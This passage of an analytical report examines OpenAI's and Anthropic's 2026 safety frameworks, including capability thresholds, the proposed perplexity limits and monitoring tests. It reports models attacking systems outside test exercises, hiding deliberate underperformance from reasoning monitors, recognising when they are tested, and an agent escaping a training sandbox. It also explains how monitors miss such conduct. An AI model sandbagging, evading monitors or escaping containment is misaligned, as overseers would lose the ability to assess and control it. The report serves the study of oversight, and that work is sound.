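The decision also stays mostly inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the advisory group, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testing is available.

It is also unclear who has been doing the preparedness work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

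### When a rival takes more risk

OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a freely available model already gives out a recipe for a toxin, a second model's refusal achieves little, but the safeguard would burden OpenAI and its legitimate users just as much.

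But the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the rival's, even if the rival's were very poor. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst cases, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

Rivals can affect the decision even if OpenAI never uses the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Safeguards that were insufficient one month could therefore be sufficient the next because a competitor had released a dangerous model in between. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's safeguards, which it said met the ordinary standard.

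### Whether OpenAI called Astra AGI

Reports of the launch differ on how firmly OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes a more hedged remark, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reasonable to call Astra the first such model if one wanted to.

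The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) went further, reporting that Brockman had said Astra "qualifies as" AGI. Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, but that Brockman personally thought "we're there". Android Authority's account fits the quotations best. Brockman made a personal claim, and a fairly loose one, since he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

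Brockman also pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Astra scored 99.9% with extra tools and 66% with the standard set-up, according to Forlini. But the foundation that runs the test said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", Information Age reported.

OpenAI's risk ratings give some reason to doubt Brockman's view. In the same week, the company placed Astra below High for AI self-improvement, meaning it judged that the model would help its researchers less than giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer. The rating doesn't strictly contradict him, because the Charter's definition of AGI only requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work. But OpenAI is better placed to judge research engineering than other kinds of work.

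No threshold in the Preparedness Framework depends on whether a model is AGI, so OpenAI needed the same safeguards whether or not Brockman was right. This is a strength of the framework, since a model can have dangerous abilities before people agree that it is AGI.

### The Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In tests that OpenAI's experts supervised without giving advice, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

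The outside evidence before release was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 problems in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, though it could have used these results to argue for a lower one and an easier release.

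The rating should have triggered the rule about halting development. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra did. OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face break-in in July, stopping some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued throughout.

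OpenAI could argue that this satisfied the rule because it began setting stricter controls as soon as it suspected a Critical ability, and had them in place when it confirmed the rating. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had a complete standard, and that the framework's list of security controls still covers only High. Under either reading, the rule is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself, without needing outside approval.

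### The safeguards, and a model that was harder to monitor

OpenAI planned for both criminals using Astra for attacks and Astra doing damage nobody had asked for. To prevent misuse, the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added systems that block dangerous answers, and reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for approved users. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity requests written to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies also tried to bypass the full set of safeguards, and none found a method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

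The second danger required safeguards inside OpenAI too. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the systems it ran on, and monitored "full trajectories", meaning Astra's written reasoning and its actions. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use.

One of these safeguards is close to a complete criterion, lacking only an outside checker. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's records would show if it failed to meet this requirement.

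Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in two of OpenAI's alignment tests. In the first, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the second, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55% of runs, and Astra in none.

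Outside testers gave more reasons for doubt. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence either way. Apollo had only three days for testing, and in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested.

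The most troubling finding was that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning was often shorter and less revealing, and it could solve harder problems without writing any. It was also much better at controlling what its reasoning revealed. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but Astra in fewer than 11% of cases.

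This is a basic weakness in the framework, because OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do. A model that deliberately underperformed could get a lower rating and weaker safeguards. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no evidence that Astra did so unprompted. Its high cybersecurity scores suggest that it was not hiding its abilities in that area, but it is harder to be sure of its rating below High for self-improvement.

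OpenAI gives two reasons for releasing the model anyway. First, Astra did not seem able to hide the long reasoning that complex tasks require, so a monitor should still catch elaborate plans. In sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that could see actions as well as reasoning missed almost nothing, although Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert in OpenAI's regular system. Second, OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a backup, and Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests.

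The second reason is partly circular. In the replay of coding tasks, OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by examining the model's reasoning. If that reasoning has become less revealing, some of the fall from 73 cases to 34 could reflect worse detection rather than better behaviour. The test with the planted way to cheat doesn't have this problem, because an attack shows up in the model's actions. But it covers only one kind of opportunity to misbehave, and OpenAI warns that finding no attacks doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

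OpenAI also promised not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not publish the limit, although it already has measures that could express one, such as the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches in a standard set of tests.

### What a reader could check

Readers can check several of the framework's requirements, and OpenAI met them. It had promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category, its reasons for releasing the model, and information about the safeguards. The system card contains all of these, including many results that reflect badly on Astra. OpenAI also announced stronger safeguards before the release, as the Critical rating required.

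The most important requirement was that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI stated that they did. An internal Safeguards Report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leaders' decision, but the public has only a summary of it. OpenAI withheld the rest partly because it could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep descriptions of weak points secret, but not to withhold how large a chance of severe harm OpenAI was prepared to accept, because attackers would gain little from knowing it.

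Even if nobody can estimate that chance reliably, OpenAI could publish a minimum that doesn't involve a probability, as the FAA does for complex software. For example, it could state how many hours skilled attackers must spend trying and failing to break the safeguards before it releases a Critical model.

Before Astra's release, the US government reviewed it under a voluntary agreement with AI companies, the details of which are not public. Forlini reports that Brockman called the arrangement "a very good partnership" but declined to explain how the process worked. According to The Next Web, he said the government had asked for no changes, but the agreement expressly gives the government no power to clear models before release.

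## OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

The Preparedness Framework binds only OpenAI and covers a few dangerous abilities. In autumn 2026 the company began to argue for broader limits, shared by every leading developer, on how capable AI may become overall before safety methods catch up. These limits would apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field.

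### The case for slowing down

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the argument with *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. He expects that AI could keep improving at its present speed until recursive self-improvement, when AI systems build their more capable successors, and he is concerned that no one is prepared for this. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

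Pachocki is particularly worried about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and he gives three reasons why this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing out any reasoning, because of better pretraining, the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text.

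Pachocki wants faster alignment work and slower growth in capability. He doesn't want that growth to stop altogether, partly because defenders will need capable AI to counter attackers who also have it. He proposed turning company policies such as the Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported on the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes a laboratory can't stay at the frontier otherwise, though he doubts that this is the right choice for researchers collectively. His position is awkward for OpenAI, but it explains why a company that favours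 a slowdown would want its rivals to slow down too.

Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the policy version in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He called for binding national rules for the few most advanced developers, and for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that developers should slow the growth of capability if they can't meet a safety bar otherwise, but he didn't say what the bars should be. For example, he wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", but he didn't define "safely", which OpenAI's mission also leaves undefined.

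OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company says it did this "at a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that a leading developer can stop work when something alarms it. But OpenAI was responding to the escape rather than applying a limit it had already published, so rivals and regulators can't use the episode to predict when it would pause again.

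### The two principles

In November 2026 OpenAI turned these calls into a proposal. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, suggested a shared measure of progress. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a follow-up to his earlier essay on slowing frontier AI development the same day.

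The first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's abilities grow. Under the second, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to Constantin, OpenAI would tie the first of these thresholds to people's ability to keep monitoring their models.

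The second principle resembles the Preparedness Framework, but the first goes further because it would apply even to a system that nobody had found to be misaligned. OpenAI's reason is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

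This conflicts with the view of Uuk and colleagues that robust alignment to the developer is enough for control. Suppose a government asks a perfectly aligned system to redesign the country's pensions, and the system produces a plan that no economist can follow. Ministers can reject the plan and the system will obey, but they can't judge the plan, and after a hundred like it their approval may be a formality. They can still halt the system but can no longer oversee it, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts both abilities as part of control.

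One could reply that a perfectly aligned system would explain its plans, or withhold any that people couldn't follow, if people wanted that. OpenAI's claim therefore holds only if some valuable plans can't be explained to people, and people are tempted to accept them anyway. Both conditions seem plausible, but neither is certain.

A more practical reason for a limit is also that nobody can yet verify that a model is perfectly aligned, and this will probably get harder as models become harder to understand. A limit on capability would protect people if a developer wrongly believed its model was aligned. Better methods of checking alignment would ease this worry, but only better human understanding would ease the worry about perfectly aligned AI. OpenAI would loosen its limits in response to either kind of progress, so its proposal at least accounts for both worries.

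### How perplexity works

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a tester takes text that was not in its training data and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The tester then averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

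L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i, given all the tokens before it. Researchers call L the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and lower is better for both measures.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, L, is about 1.03, with most of it coming from the third token, and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

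Pachocki argues that this simple process is the source of most of a model's intelligence, and that other training methods mostly make use of that intelligence. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to learn something about what the program does. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a text that is mostly predictable can be recorded with less data.

OpenAI's published figures are values of L. The conversions below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, because machine-learning researchers normally do. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is one divided by the perplexity.

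| Point on OpenAI's scale | L | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Mathematical breakthroughs begin | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects a further change | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

With base-2 logarithms, the perplexities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be about 2.0 and 1.9, but the models would rank in the same order.

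OpenAI's current models score below 0.8. GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-3.5 despite a seemingly tiny difference in score, and models at about 0.76 began to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

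### How fast the score is falling

METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's data to work out how quickly its models were improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they fitted two straight lines to the scores of the models since GPT-3.5. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

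At the recent rate, OpenAI would take five to six months to get from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects the next change. At the earlier rate, it would take roughly three years. A committee that reviewed a limit once a year could keep up with the earlier rate, but at the recent rate OpenAI might cross the whole interval between two reviews.

The fast rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the curve is steep because of the backlog, and progress should slow once OpenAI has worked through it. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that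 OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

Broader measures of capability have not accelerated in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Perplexity measures the prediction of one token at a time, so it wouldn't capture how much a model gains from reasoning at length.

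### Perplexity as a limit

Perplexity has several advantages as a measure. Lorica points out that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also track it during pretraining, so a limit could take effect long before anyone considered releasing the model. It would probably be hard for a model to score badly on purpose, because testers measure perplexity before the later training that teaches the model to pursue goals. The Preparedness Framework's tests are more vulnerable to deliberate underperformance.

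The biggest weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to reason, write code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated those two models as nearly the same.

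Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He studied reasoning models that anyone can download, and estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best of these models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which he says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

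In practice the effect might be smaller. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but thinks any limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. One drawback is that a cap would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, and then presumably make a larger jump when the cap rose.

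These objections mean that a single number would be a poor limit, but Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as allowing other measurements alongside loss, so they don't defeat it.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, and their negative logarithms each add up to 300. If one company's software splits the file into 400 tokens and the other's splits it into 300 longer ones, the models score 0.75 and 1.0 respectively. Dividing by characters instead easily fixes this, since both models then score 0.3. But Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its own figures for the change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

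The choice of test text is harder to fix. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which other companies don't have and which may suit OpenAI's models. A shared standard would need a common text that stayed secret, and probably several kinds of text. Developers under a cap would also gain by making a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of the temptation on an ordinary benchmark. They could do this, for instance, by leaving out training data that resembled the test.

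Another problem is that the first principle would limit AI "relative to people", but perplexity only compares models with one another, and no score corresponds to human intelligence. Pachocki wrote in September that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence, and that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough areas without surpassing them in all. Someone would have to decide which score represents too large a lead. Experience is little help so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

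### When a check is due, and when a model passes

These weaknesses matter less if perplexity is used only to trigger a check. Car owners can use mileage to decide when to have their brakes inspected, even though it is a crude guide to wear. A developer could similarly stop and examine its safeguards when a model reaches a perplexity of 2.0, but that figure wouldn't show that the safeguards were sufficient.

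Linking this trigger to monitoring makes some sense. If better pretraining lets models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, a falling perplexity score is a rough warning that monitoring is about to get harder. Two models with the same perplexity can still differ in how easily people can monitor them, though. For example, o3 writes out long reasoning that a monitor can read, and GPT-4o generally does not.

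OpenAI's second principle needs a separate test for each threshold, with its own pass mark. Monitorability is a reasonable subject for the first test, since people who can't tell what a model is doing will also struggle to judge its alignment. But OpenAI's monitors usually missed GPT-6 Astra's deliberate underperformance while catching nearly all its sabotage, so the same model could fail one reasonable test of monitorability and pass another.

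A usable test would therefore have to specify at least the following:

- **The misbehaviour.** Monitors might have to catch sabotage, attempts to escape a sandbox, and deliberate underperformance. Underperformance is especially hard to catch from actions alone, because it can look like an honest mistake.
- **What the monitor sees.** It could have access to the model's reasoning, its actions, its internal activity or all of these. The test should give it no more than the developer's monitors have in everyday use.
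- **How hard the model tries to hide.** A model that isn't trying to hide anything is easy to monitor, so the test should include models with instructions or training to evade detection.
- **The pass mark.** This needs both a minimum share of misbehaviour caught and a maximum rate of false alarms. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 1,000 false alarms to review daily.
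- **The number of trials.** If a monitor catches all of 300 independent staged attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar attempts. After only 30, the tester could rule out only a miss rate above about 10%.
- **The tester and the result of failing.** Someone outside the company would need access to the model before release, and a failure would have to stop training or internal use as well as sales.

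The figures for 300 trials hold only if real misbehaviour resembles the staged kind. A developer might train a model to produce reasoning that looks clear but leaves out what matters, though testers can reduce this risk by keeping the test cases out of training. The model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Testers have no equally simple remedy for that, so a pass should probably expire after a fixed time or whenever the developer changes the model substantially.

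### What OpenAI leaves open

The proposal does not include such a test. Constantin notes that it also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. It gives no timetable for agreeing on any of this. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That seems right, since the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, but OpenAI doesn't identify who would decide on society's behalf.

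Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concludes in his commentary on the proposal (2026) that it is "a fancy" way of saying there are no limits. This is accurate today, because the first principle contains no figure that a developer could exceed. But he gives too little weight to the second principle, which would place the burden of proof on the developer. If OpenAI and its rivals added a threshold and a test, they would have a rule that could stop a training run.

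Altman responds to criticism by saying that this is a high-level idea whose details matter. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he hopes that the field can agree to common limits, and links the idea to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. Companies have good reason to agree on shared rules before choosing numbers. Unless they measure perplexity the same way, a limit of 0.7 would mean something different for each of them. A company that stopped at its own limit would also fall behind rivals that carried on, possibly including the least careful one. And if one company proposed the first number, the others might suspect it of choosing one that suited its own next model.

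This argument supports waiting before setting a number for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI has no provisional limit of its own. The company can already compare its next model with its previous ones on the same text, and Mowshowitz considers that comparison the most important one at first. It could also set a pass mark on its existing monitoring tests. OpenAI would lose ground to competitors if it stopped alone, but Pachocki has already promised that it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". If OpenAI published a figure, outsiders could tell when withholding was needed.

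## Anthropic: risk made "very small", and a slower pace

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a plan for slowing down on the same day that OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices "we can make them very small."

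### Three meanings of "safe"

Amodei is talking about the whole field of AI. Anthropic also uses "safe" in two narrower senses, one for how Claude behaves and one for the safeguards around a model.

The behavioural sense of "safe" comes from Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values that Anthropic tries to give the model in training. The constitution uses "broadly safe" mainly to mean not undermining appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current stage of its development. Claude may argue with an instruction or refuse it, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or evade monitoring to get its way. Anthropic ranks safety in this sense above the model's own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and could leave Claude with bad values that nobody has noticed.

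This is closer to control than to safety as engineers define it, and it sets no limit on how often the model can fail. If testers caught Claude sabotaging its overseers in three of a thousand trials, they couldn't tell from the constitution whether three was too many to release the model.

One sense of "safe" comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which a model is safe enough if its safeguards match its dangerous abilities.

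Anthropic could succeed in both these narrower senses while the field remained dangerous. Even if Claude never resisted correction and nobody got past its safeguards, a rival's model could still help someone start a pandemic. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 to justify rewriting its scaling policy.

### The scaling policy's four thresholds

Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds and covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

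| Threshold | What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its present protections or better ones |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |
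| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and on the overall risk |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue much stronger security, log all critical AI development work, assess alignment and publish its findings |

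Anthropic's current protections, which it calls ASL-3, include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and security against model theft.

Alongside its own plans, Anthropic sets a higher standard that it thinks the whole industry should meet. At each threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. For misalignment, the developer must show that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the first and third thresholds but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced on its own.

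The policy doesn't define "strong". Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that decision.

Some of Anthropic's lesser goals are easier to test than these thresholds. The company keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements. One goal, described in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for getting past its own weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, compared the two sets of findings, and reported success in October 2026. This goal has a measure, a minimum and a date, but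 Anthropic judged the result itself, and roadmap goals are not "hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the only stated penalty for missing one is that it would "reflect poorly" on the company.

### How the promise to pause changed

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed some flexibility. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Otherwise, the commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

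Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite on 24 February. The company now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
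- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation and may also be the most likely. According to Parekh's (2026) summary of Amodei's essay in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Clear evidence of a safe lead will therefore be hard to find, and a single reckless rival is enough to rule out the second commitment.

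Anthropic's reason was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

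The argument has some force, but it depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier doing more good than harm. Amodei believes it does, because other companies copy good safety practices to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He also admits that leading the field speeds it up. Anthropic isn't well placed to judge which effect is larger, because its own survival is at stake.

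Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of that board, must approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the risks already posed by other companies' models. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals doesn't require board approval.

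In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom is useful to a company that wants to be careful, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to an optional pause.

### What the risk reports found

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. Its risk ratings rose during 2026. In April, it judged the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that its current standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and disclosed a stronger internal model that it didn't plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release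 stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Despite the higher rating, the company was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios.

In the August report, Anthropic also admitted a gap in one of the safeguards in the table above. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, for eleven months from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't cover conversations with contractors. Anthropic's disclosure counts in favour of the reports, but the policy had treated these classifiers as a basic protection throughout that time.

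Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's reasoning. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

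The sharpest disagreement is over the threshold for automated research, which has the clearest number in the policy. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities advance at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly be a large part of the reason, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

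Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the algorithms three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, a year would bring two such increases, one after the other:

9 × 9 = 81 times

By November METR had studied a good deal of private data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the speedup. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, with the threshold of 2 near the middle. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section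 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Both commitments to delay depend on the answer, and so does a rule that an outside expert must review any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of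 the policy.

### The September plan

Staff at AI laboratories called for a slower pace in an open letter in July 2026. Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up.

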